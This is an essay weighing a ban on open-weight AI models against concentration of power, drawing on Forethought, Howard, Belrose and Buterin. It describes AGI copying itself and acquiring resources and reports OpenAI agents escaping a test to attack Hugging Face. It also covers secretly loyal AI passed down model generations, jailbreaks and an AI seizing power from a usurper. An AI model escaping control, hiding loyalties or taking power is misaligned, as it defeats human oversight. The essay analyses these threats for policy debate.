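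Aguirre thinks AGI would spread further without anyone's permission. He compares released AGI to invasive species such as the cane toad, the zebra mussel and the kudzu vine, which spread through places with few defences and are then almost impossible to remove. AGI could likewise acquire resources, protect itself and multiply. Unlike those species, it could also earn money, rent servers for its copies and improve its own design. He expects that by the time people demanded strict regulation, AGI would hold so many important jobs that no human institution could change course quickly.

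The comparison to cane toads is right about how easily copies spread, but a toad can feed itself in almost any warm, wet place, while an AI needs specialised chips that somebody owns and pays for. An AGI that earned enough money could rent those chips, but only as long as people sold it computing time.

Closed AGI could escape as well. Aguirre mentions leaks, theft and a model sending out its own weights, and OpenAI's closed agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The more likely such an escape is, the less open release adds to the danger. If closed weights had a 30 per cent chance of getting out, publishing them would add 70 percentage points to the chance of uncontrolled copies. If the chance was already 90 per cent, publishing would add only 10. Better security at closed developers therefore strengthens the case against open release.

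### Who can run the copies

Large models need expensive hardware. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the memory of Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip as 288 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill most of the memory of two chips. Running many copies at once, as a company would to replace its staff, takes far more hardware.

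Ordinary computers can run smaller models. Qwen 3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at the same compression, and the software developer Simon Willison has run it on his laptop (Willison, 2024). It scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model available to the public. The models people can run at home are therefore much weaker than the ones they could rent.

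Renting machines brings back some of the control that publication removed, because a hosting company can refuse a customer or cut one off. Someone who wants to escape all supervision needs to own the machines, as the unscrupulous builder Ilya Sutskever feared in his early email would. States and large companies can afford enough of them, but they are also the actors most able to train their own models. Open release saves them time and money but doesn't determine whether they get powerful AI.

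Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped OpenAI recruit, and that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He worried more about openness as systems became more powerful, so his email is better evidence for restrictions that tighten as models improve than for a ban on all publishing.

### Attackers and defenders

The dangers of misuse and of being outcompeted overlap in cybersecurity, because an AI that can break into computers, or a person who owns such an AI, can take resources without competing for them in a market.

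According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, and the US standards agency NIST confirmed only that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, which does not show that it matched Mythos Preview. If the claim is right, organisations that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview had about five months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone could download an equivalent.

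Attackers already use open models. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made open-source tool for testing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. The developer of a closed model might have noticed and closed the account, a safeguard that open release removes. But the attacker might also have succeeded with a closed model or older tools.

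Cyber defenders want open models too. The House Homeland Security Committee has asked whether American defenders must choose between expensive or restricted US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

Aguirre replies that the United States and its allies already have excellent virologists, physicists and security experts, so giving everybody an expert helps their enemies more. This argument is persuasive for governments and for weapons, but weaker for a small hospital or a rural bank, which has no security experts and would gain a great deal from a cheap one. Whether it gains enough depends on how quickly it fixes the weaknesses the model finds, since an attacker needs only one unfixed weakness.

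### A closer race

Openness might also affect how careful developers are. Alexander (2015) wrote *Should AI Be Open?* in response to the founding of OpenAI, which then promised to make its work freely available. He imagined scientists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but a small mistake in building it destroys half the world. They post the instructions to every household, and within a week such mistakes have destroyed both hemispheres.

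Alexander described AI development as a race between Dr Good, who tests her system for as long as safety requires, and Dr Amoral, who wants to finish first and works faster because he skips the tests. Dr Good can win only if the best researchers join her and give her a lead. If she publishes their discoveries, Dr Amoral can download them and catch up, so the most careless developer in the world sets the pace.

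In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom defended a more cautious version of this view. He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good for society. Closer to the arrival of advanced AI, however, openness about source code and scientific results could make the race so close that any developer who accepted delays or weaker performance for safety would lose. A developer with a six-month lead can spend four months on testing and still be first, but one with a two-month lead can't. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and developers' goals was probably good in the long run too.

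Alexander and Bostrom were both concerned with sharing research, and published weights reveal much less than published research does. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the full information about training data that the strict definition of open source requires. A rival who downloads the weights can use the model but doesn't get instructions for training the next one.

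Open weights still let new competitors in. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 instead of training a large model from scratch. But such companies mostly compete below the frontier. In Mozilla's ranking from 1 September 2026, the four strongest models were closed and the next four were open. If the open ones disappeared, the leading company's nearest rival would still be another closed developer with the same reasons to hurry. As long as open models stay some distance behind, they add little to the pressure on the leading companies.

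Alexander's argument also depends on two stated assumptions: that AI might go from the level of a cow to far beyond humans in weeks, and that such an AI would be very hard to control. He granted that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, openness would make the most sense, because it would stop anyone from gaining too much power through sole possession of AI. Progress since 2015 has been fast, but it has taken years, and outsiders have been able to measure much of it. Control looks less secure, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, does not currently favour pushing for a ban, which fits this mixed record.

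### How far open models trail the frontier

How far open models lag behind closed ones matters for almost every argument about openness. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, a range that includes the five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model.

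Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, made its own estimate of about 4.4 months from METR's data. At the same moment, closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. The length of task that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. The lag L is the time closed models took to cover that distance:

L = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also found that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

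Later evidence suggests the lag may be growing instead. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that the gap could grow to about nine. It says this is because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and because American developers have become better at preventing distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Because the lag can grow this much within a few months, it is a poor basis for long-term forecasts in either direction.

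Estimates of the lag for Chinese models, most of which are open, were already longer. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cited Epoch's finding that these models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the gap at about eight months in May, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

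The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of web programming, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, but only fourth on the broader Artificial Analysis index. A model can match the frontier in one kind of work and be months behind in another, so the lag that matters to a worker is the one in her own occupation. The estimates range from about four to nine months, well short of two years.

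### What a lag of months means for a ban

Suppose closed models will reach some dangerous ability in month 24, and open models will follow six months later. These figures are invented, but they show what each policy could achieve:

| Policy | When a closed model has the ability | When anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| Open release ends, closed development continues | Month 24 | Only after a theft, a leak or a breach of the ban |
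| Closed developers pause in month 18, open release continues | Not during the pause | Month 30, if open developers keep their pace |
| Both stop in month 18 | Not while both hold | Not while both hold |

Ending open release does not by itself delay the first appearance of the ability. It can keep the weights out of general circulation, which matters if the danger comes from copies that nobody can switch off. But a company that wants to replace its staff can buy the closed model in month 24. For workers, the ban delays only the cheaper version, until closed developers lower their prices. The same holds for gradual disempowerment, since a board can hand its decisions to a closed model as easily as to an open one.

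If only closed developers paused, open models would catch up in six months, the length of their lag. Catching up might take longer if open developers depend on distilling closed models, because they would have no better models to learn from. The House committees believe that much of Chinese models' apparent progress came from American ones, and in July a White House official said Moonshot may have run a hidden platform to distill them. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their advances.

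The case for a ban is therefore much stronger if it would allow developers of closed frontier models to stop advancing them. Dario Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, above all China. But under a ban on publishing models, a Chinese company could still train them and keep them private. The company would still be a rival, and outsiders would find its models harder to examine.

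It is also unclear whether any lead would be long enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that what feels safe depends more on fear of losing to China than on the measured gap, so the demand to get further ahead first could become permanent.

Closed developers could commit in advance to stop at a stated level of AI capability if nobody was publishing weights, and let outsiders check that they had stopped. This would show that a ban on open release would make a stop possible. The commitment would have to bind all the closed developers, because they are each other's nearest rivals. Without it, a ban would leave them with fewer competitors and no duty to slow down.

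Companies do not seem to treat a longer lead as a reason to stop. If the estimates are right, closed models' lead over open ones grew in the autumn of 2026 from about four months to six or more. Anthropic still moved from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's pauses followed failures by its own agents. This evidence covers only a few months, and the estimates use different methods.

Testers could also find out whether a ban would come too late. They could further train the strongest weights already in circulation, on a budget that a criminal group or a small state could afford, and measure whether the resulting model reached the dangerous ability. If it did, the ability would spread even if closed developers stopped completely.

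## How restriction could concentrate power

A ban on open release would leave the strongest models with a few companies, and with any government that can give those companies orders. Supporters of a ban accept this because they fear what everyone else might do with such models. Opponents are more afraid of those companies and governments, because rulers have always needed other people and AI could end that need. They can fear this without thinking badly of today's executives and officials.

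### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers to arrest protesters, collect taxes and guard borders, and these people can refuse, stall, leak or strike. A dictator can punish one soldier who disobeys but cannot force a whole army to obey.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the strategic effects of advanced AI. They argue that AI more capable than human experts would let a leader replace soldiers, officials and workers with systems loyal to him alone. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, and the leader could later replace even the people who had helped him take power.

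AI would not have to replace every soldier first. Let s be the share of the armed forces that a plotter needs on his side, a the share that consists of AI loyal to him, and h the share of the human soldiers who would follow him. He has enough support if

a + (1 − a) × h ≥ s

Suppose a coup plotter needs half of the armed forces, and one human soldier in five would follow him. Without AI he fails. He succeeds once AI loyal to him makes up 37.5 per cent of the forces, because a fifth of the remaining 62.5 per cent adds the 12.5 per cent he still needs. These figures are invented, and the real threshold may be far below half. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from stepping in. If a tenth of the forces is enough, a plotter whose AI makes up that tenth needs no human supporters.

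Like Kulveit and colleagues, the 80,000 Hours Podcast's *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* links the rise of democracy to countries' need for educated citizens. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, but in a coup someone deliberately takes advantage of countries no longer needing those citizens. Who holds the most capable AI then matters a great deal, and restriction helps determine who that is.

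### Surveillance and robot armies

Buterin's 2023 essay explains the danger with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a brutal empire had to rely on local agents, and its leaders could attend to only so much, so people far from the capital kept some freedom and opponents had places to hide and regroup. Buterin thinks modern transport had weakened the protection of distance by the 1940s, and that this partly explains the great totalitarian empires of that time. He expects AI to remove the limit on leaders' attention as well.

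He pointed out that OpenAI then served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, or 200,000 customers per employee. He feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country. The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for some 16 million people, or one for roughly every 180. At OpenAI's ratio, it would have needed 80. The comparison is rough, because watching people is harder than answering their questions, but a state that needs 91,000 watchers has to recruit, pay and trust far more people than one that needs 80.

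Buterin also describes how governments already let protests go ahead, use surveillance to identify the people who took part, and quietly go after them later. He thinks a totalitarian government could stay in power forever if no place were free of such surveillance.

Robot armies would remove another check on power, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. Buterin credits people who chose not to follow orders with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the opening of the Berlin Wall and saving lives during the Holocaust. A leader who needs human soldiers must also give them a reason to fight, even a bad one. Hitler spent years persuading Germans that they needed more land. Buterin imagines that a dictator with a robot army could get drunk, become angry at people on Twitter and invade a neighbouring country within two hours.

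Human refusal is an unreliable check on leaders, since many people obeyed the orders that made the Holocaust possible. Robots trained to refuse illegal orders might do so more consistently than frightened conscripts. But a leader who could have the robots retrained could remove that protection from all of them at once, while he would have to win over or replace conscripts one by one.

### Howard on licensing

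The dangers Buterin describes come from rulers who want control. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that well-meant safety rules could also concentrate power. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, and possibly licences to build or release them.

Howard argues that because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, as they can a computer or a pen, no developer can guarantee that it will never do harm. Regulators who insist on a guarantee therefore have to keep the model itself away from the public and allow access only through a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.

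People inside the company would still have the full model. They could retrain it for new purposes, study its inner workings and use it to build its successor, which would widen their lead. If AI became extremely powerful, everyone who cared about money or power would want the same access. Rich companies and states could train their own models, while others could get existing ones through bribery, blackmail or theft. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies or at the agency that issued the licences. Howard thought this agency could become the most powerful group in the world.

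He also claimed that governments could not really enforce such limits, because models are easy to copy and people could pool their home computers to train new ones. This seems to undercut his fear of monopoly, since licensing would not concentrate power if anyone could get a model anyway. He answered that the weights would reach large companies, governments, organised criminals and people with the right friends, while people who obeyed the law would have only the narrow service.

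Training a rival model has become more expensive since Howard put the cost at about 100 million dollars. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The higher cost strengthens Howard's warning about a small group of owners, but it weakens his hope that volunteers with gaming computers could keep up with them.

Howard would regulate how people use AI instead of how developers build it. Anyone who did harm with a model would be liable, and operators would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. He reasoned that a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful. OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, which is a strong counterexample. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but then rules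 on use would have to apply inside the laboratory.

He also thought there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was below 1 per cent. Progress since then has made that estimate much harder to believe. His argument about access does not depend on it, because he was describing a world in which AI does become extremely powerful. In that world, who had the full model would matter more, and sooner.

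### Belrose on pauses

Nora Belrose wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* in 2023, for a debate about whether governments should stop the training of more capable models. One of her arguments is that a pause could end in a sudden jump that hands immense power to one AI system or a few. If a pause covers training but not the design of chips, hardware keeps improving in the meantime. She assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will continue to double every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a pause of t years, developers could buy more computing power for the same money by a factor of

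2^(t/2.5)

That is 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, capabilities could jump before anyone had adapted. The first developer to use the accumulated hardware might be far ahead of everyone else, including the people meant to check it.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. By the same formula, two years would add about 74 per cent and six months about 15 per cent. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 would have added about 1 per cent. Governments could also lift a long pause in stages, but Belrose doubts they would manage this well and expects the decision to become a political fight that has little to do with safety.

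A ban on publishing weights would not create this stockpile by itself, because closed developers would keep training on each new generation of chips. Belrose's objection does apply to a ban meant to let those developers stop training too.

She also expects a pause in only some countries to shift power to less careful developers. Illegal laboratories would rent hardware abroad, researchers who cared least about safety would join them or work for companies elsewhere, and governments that had not joined the pause would invest more to get ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, includes the argument that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

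Even if every country joined a pause, Belrose thinks the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She refers readers to other essays in the debate instead of arguing this herself. This is the weakest part of her case as it stands, because states already inspect each other's chemical plants under a treaty without a world government. Belrose replies that countries gave up chemical weapons because these are far less useful than AGI would be, which is a reason to expect cheating on a pause.

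A reader of Belrose's guest post on LessWrong objected that she had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, the reader argued, so a pause needs less justification if AI does carry one. The reader thought the real question was whether other countries would join. Belrose agrees it is doubtful that they would, but she would oppose a pause even if every country joined, because of what enforcing it would require.

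### Routes to a coup

Forethought describes three ways a small group could use control over AI to take control of a state. Leaders could openly make AI in the army or the government loyal to themselves. Someone inside an AI company could make its AI secretly loyal to them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A secret loyalty could spread from one generation of AI to the next. A chief executive might first replace his engineers with AI that follows his instructions, then order it to build a successor that secretly serves him. That successor would build the same loyalty into the next. An army that later bought weapons designed by these systems might find nothing wrong when testing them, particularly if its inspectors had weaker AI than the company. Today's deceptive models are basic and easy to expose, and Forethought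 does not think anyone could do this unnoticed yet.

The routes to a coup need different conditions, so different safeguards apply to them:

| Route | What the plotters do | What they need first | Safeguard Forethought proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | A leader orders military AI to seize power, and it obeys him even though the order is illegal | Armed forces that rely on autonomous weapons | Several officials must approve major orders |
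| Secret loyalty | A developer activates a loyalty hidden in the weapons | Armed forces that rely on autonomous weapons, and weak inspection | The army buys from several independent AI projects |
| Hacking | A small group takes over some weapons and disables the rest | Much better hacking AI than the defenders have | Defenders use such AI to secure vital systems first |
| Secret arms build-up | AI and robots design and make weapons without human workers who could raise the alarm | Advanced weapons research and automated factories | Several government bodies oversee such research and factories |
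| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | A leader uses AI for strategy, propaganda, surveillance and selective prosecution | Much better AI advice than his opponents have | Other parties and institutions get the same AI |

A president could take over gradually without robot soldiers. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, he could use those powers against his opponents and ignore his friends' offences. He could also replace officials who might refuse to cooperate, including those who run elections.

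More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they were rare in mature democracies. Forethought explains why the protection these democracies usually have might fail, but it does not show that anyone will manage to break it. Its examples of AI-enabled coups are invented, and it does not estimate how likely they are.

Restricting open release would mainly make access to powerful AI more exclusive. A president could order drones loyal to him with or without a ban, but a ban would leave fewer people outside government and the large companies with AI good enough to notice what he was doing.

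### Two disputes in 2026

Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 show how much control a state already has over closed models without owning them. The better-known one began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the order required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model.

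The order did not mention American users. Anthropic cut them off as well because it could not check nationality in real time, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration Drops AI Controls*. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that the department acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and sent officials to Washington. It said the reported jailbreak was narrow, and later said it had trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases.

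The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. Fable 5 returned to the public, but Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted American organisations.

Supporters of restriction can point out that the government reacted at once to a suspected danger and the company then improved its safeguards. Neither step would have helped much if people had already downloaded the weights. But one department's order also cut off customers worldwide, and the company regained them by negotiating with officials. For a few days, the government decided which organisations could use one of the strongest hacking models. A hundred organisations are far too many for a conspiracy, but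 a less scrupulous government could approve fewer.

The other dispute concerned military use of Anthropic's models. In March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk. News Anyway says the government usually reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries and had reportedly never before publicly applied it to an American one. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. One, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the label, finding that the company had not met the strict requirements for doing so. In the other, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction that paused it. The underlying suit was still pending in early July.

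The Pentagon dispute tests one of Forethought's proposals, that AI companies write limits on government use into their contracts, partly because a government cannot change a contract on its own. The label shows that a government can pressure a supplier without changing the contract, although the injunction shows that courts can still intervene. A company that can refuse the army plays a role similar to a soldier who refuses an order, but only as long as the company is independent.

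Having several suppliers protects customers, but it also makes each supplier's refusal less effective. When Fable 5 disappeared, its users could switch to another company's model. A defence ministry that dislikes one company's limits can likewise look for a more willing supplier. An open-weight model of equal quality would restrict the ministry even less, because the army could run it without permission and remove its safeguards.

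### Would open weights spread power more evenly?

Publishing weights gives everyone the same model but not the same computing power. If a government can run a million copies and a citizens' group can run ten, the government has 100,000 times as many AI workers. It would keep that advantage in surveillance, propaganda and weapons research, where the number of workers matters. Howard's fear that a few people will own the computers therefore counts against openness as much as against licensing.

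Checking the powerful may take far fewer copies of an AI. Ten good AI assistants could read a ministry's budget or look for flaws in a voting system. They could also help an auditor test a model for hidden loyalties, a task at which Forethought fears inspectors will fail if their AI is too weak. Open-weight models would be most useful for this kind of scrutiny, provided they were close enough to the frontier.

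How close open models need to be to the best models depends on the speed of progress. If the best models double in capability every six months, an open model that is six months behind is half as capable. If AI began to speed up its own development and capability doubled every month, the best models would be 64 times as capable as an open model six months behind. These figures are illustrative, but Forethought likewise warns that a delay of a few months could one day mean an enormous gap. Openness may therefore protect people best in the years before AI research speeds up.

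Wide access could also help plotters. A group of officers with no special position could use a downloaded model to plan a coup, write propaganda or attack military networks, and would need fewer accomplices than before. The government's defenders would have the same model and more computers, but surprise might still favour the plotters.

Forethought does not recommend publishing everything. It would share general planning and strategy skills widely, at least with all political parties. People who secure vital systems would get hacking skills before anyone else. Employees and auditors would share the ability to do AI research, and several government bodies would oversee weapons research. Forethought thinks the worst arrangement is for a single actor to hold a dangerous capability, and that sharing it among several monitored users keeps the risk of a coup low without giving it to terrorists.

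Publishing the weights of one general model would give everyone all these skills at once, since users can remove any limits the developer adds. Forethought's scheme therefore requires closed models for the most dangerous skills, but with access for many people. Anyone who accepts its analysis can support a ban on publishing such models and still oppose a monopoly.

In 2023 Buterin asked people on three platforms whether they would rather let one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay the technology by ten years for everyone. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, in seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small, and the respondents were his own followers. He wondered whether the public might prefer to ban research on extremely advanced AI outright and require developers to open-source whatever remained legal.

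Such a rule would avoid monopoly by denying the most advanced AI to everyone, including governments. It would be harder to enforce than the common proposal to restrict only open release, because it would have to cover secret state projects. But the common proposal would leave the most powerful models with the people Buterin trusts least.

### One national project

If only the government could develop AI, a single state project would replace the competing companies. A commission of the US Congress has already called for an AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

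Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, compares one project with several. Merging the companies into one project would end the race between them, so they would no longer skip safety tests to beat each other. The project would be easier to protect from spies, since it could use the government's best security and there would be fewer systems to defend. With all the computers in one place, the United States might get further ahead of China, which could let it slow down when the danger was greatest.

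Each of these benefits could shrink once other countries responded. Suppose the United States has three developers with 40 units of computing power each, and China has three with 30 each. Each American developer has a third more computing power than each Chinese one. If only the United States merges its developers, the merged project has four times as much as any Chinese developer. If China merges its developers too, the American lead falls back to a third. China might also try harder to steal the American model, because there would be only one worth stealing. And a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to slow down, however large its lead.

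Competition can also make companies safer. They look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible. Governments could regulate the race between companies without merging them. Forethought therefore expects a single project to reduce racing at home, perhaps only slightly, and cannot tell whether it would increase or decrease racing with China.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Several centres of power would become one or two, and no rival would have the expertise or incentive to expose wrongdoing. The public would probably get worse AI later, because the merged project would have no competitors. The project and the government would also depend on each other more.

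Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but they call this a best guess under great uncertainty. They are most confident that nobody should be very sure a merger would be good. Their comparison is a rough research note, and much depends on risks that nobody can measure, such as the chance that a president would misuse the project or that a rushed company would lose control of its AI. Someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely could accept their reasoning and still prefer one project.

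### Building in oversight

A government that went ahead anyway could reduce the danger. Forethought prefers a partnership with private companies to full nationalisation, and would let several companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Committees of the legislature, the courts and, ideally, allied governments would supervise the project. Written rules would forbid anyone to use the project to benefit a person or party, and no official could take major decisions alone.

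Some safeguards would work inside the laboratory. Separate teams of people would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. The laboratory would record who used the most capable models and for what. Staff could store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, then check the running model against it to see whether anyone had changed the model. The law would protect employees who reported abuses, and the AI could alert outsiders if someone asked it for help with a coup.

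One of Forethought's main safeguards is for armies to buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty or security flaw in one supplier's systems does not affect the rest. This would be impossible under a single project, which would supply every system. The people best able to inspect its models would also work for it, and any AI they used to help might share the same hidden loyalty.

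Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring the other safeguards once it had enormous power. Companies share their AI because they would otherwise lose customers, but a state monopoly would share it only because of a rule, which the government could change. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. Leaders also have a reason to agree on limits early, while none of them knows who will control the strongest AI. Both replies make it urgent to adopt the rules before the project succeeds.

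A joint project of several governments would at least prevent one head of state from controlling everything. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this idea, though the group says it does not plan to continue most of the work. In an interview about the series, Rose Hadshar of Forethought discusses the "Intelsat model", named after the international organisation that ran communications satellites. Governments would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure, under a voting structure that would have to satisfy both the United States and its partners. The interview also covers whether the first developer of AGI could become a world government in practice. Sharing control among governments would not remove that risk for citizens whose own government had no vote.

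### Would government-only AI spare unaided people?

A state monopoly could protect wages only if the state kept its AI out of most jobs. If officials sold the AI's services to employers, the ceiling on wages would fall as it would with a private supplier, unless the state chose to charge a high price. If they kept it for defence and research, private employers would still need people. But the public would lose most of the benefits, such as cheaper medicine, and would face constant pressure from countries that used AI more freely. Existing open models would also remain in use.

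People's influence would be harder to protect than their wages, because a government with AI soldiers, police and officials would depend less on its citizens even if they all still had jobs elsewhere.

Survival could depend on the AI as well as on its owners. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a person who seizes power with AI makes it very easy for the AI to take power itself. The usurper has to trust the AI with weapons and cannot easily ask people to watch it, since he has just taken power from them. Legitimate governments could keep more human guards, but each guard they replaced with AI would bring them closer to the same position.

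A government with no competitors at home could choose to replace people slowly, which a company in a crowded market cannot easily do. But it would be making that choice while its AI reduced its need for the people it was protecting.

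## What a halt would take, and the rules short of one

Premise 4, that a halt on open development would prevent the shift from people to AI at an acceptable cost, assumes that a government could enforce a halt. In *Where the Weight Lies*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. A government would need to define the models it bans, pass a law that courts will uphold and have a place to enforce it. It would also need the agreement of other countries whose companies publish models, above all China.

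### Which models to ban

A ban on all published weights would cover even a student's program for recognising birdsong, so the law has to define a powerful model. The easiest measure is the amount of computing used in training. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs most export controls, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for the weights of closed models. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

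A training run of that size is hard to hide. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about 13,000 chips need three months to perform 10^26 operations. But developers keep finding methods that need less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over four years, and 130 chips will be able to do it in three months. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the rules would cover smaller and smaller developers.

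China's government proposed further measures in October 2026. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists as criteria a threshold of two trillion parameters (another word for weights) and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. A developer can avoid the first by training a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The second rises as AI improves, but a model drops out of the top ten once ten better ones appear, even though it is as capable as before. A ban based on rank would therefore only delay publication.

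Regulators could instead test what a model can do. This works best for narrow dangers, such as helping someone make a virus. The ability to replace workers is much harder to separate from ordinary usefulness, because the same model can help one firm's accountants and replace another's. A law against outcompeting people would have to ban models for being good at work, which is why people want them.

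### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and until the late 1990s US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export only weak versions, many with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used more than a hundred computers to find one such key in eight days.

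The rules did not stop the software from spreading. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. US officials investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The rules treated printed books more leniently than disks, so his supporters later published the program's source code on paper, carried it to Europe and scanned it back into computers.

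Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption code, sued the US government in 1995. He argued that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A panel of federal appeal judges agreed with him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules, and the Supreme Court never decided the question.

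The rules still did lasting harm. Many programs kept support for the weak export keys long after they needed it, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use that support to break into supposedly secure web connections. A ban on powerful open models could also leave ordinary users with weaker tools while determined people found a way round it.

When the United States tried to contain encryption software such as PGP, other countries already had the knowledge to write it, and a small team could do so on ordinary computers. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, so a government has a much better chance of stopping a model's first publication than it had with PGP. Once a model was published, though, people could copy it just as easily.

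### Are weights speech?

Bernstein's argument rested on source code being a language programmers use to explain ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly work as instructions for machines. Zimmermann's supporters could print his program because people could read it. A trillion weights would fill a billion pages at a thousand numbers a page, and nobody could learn much by reading them.

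*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing AI, likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity, so courts should treat them as "pure speech" and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary.

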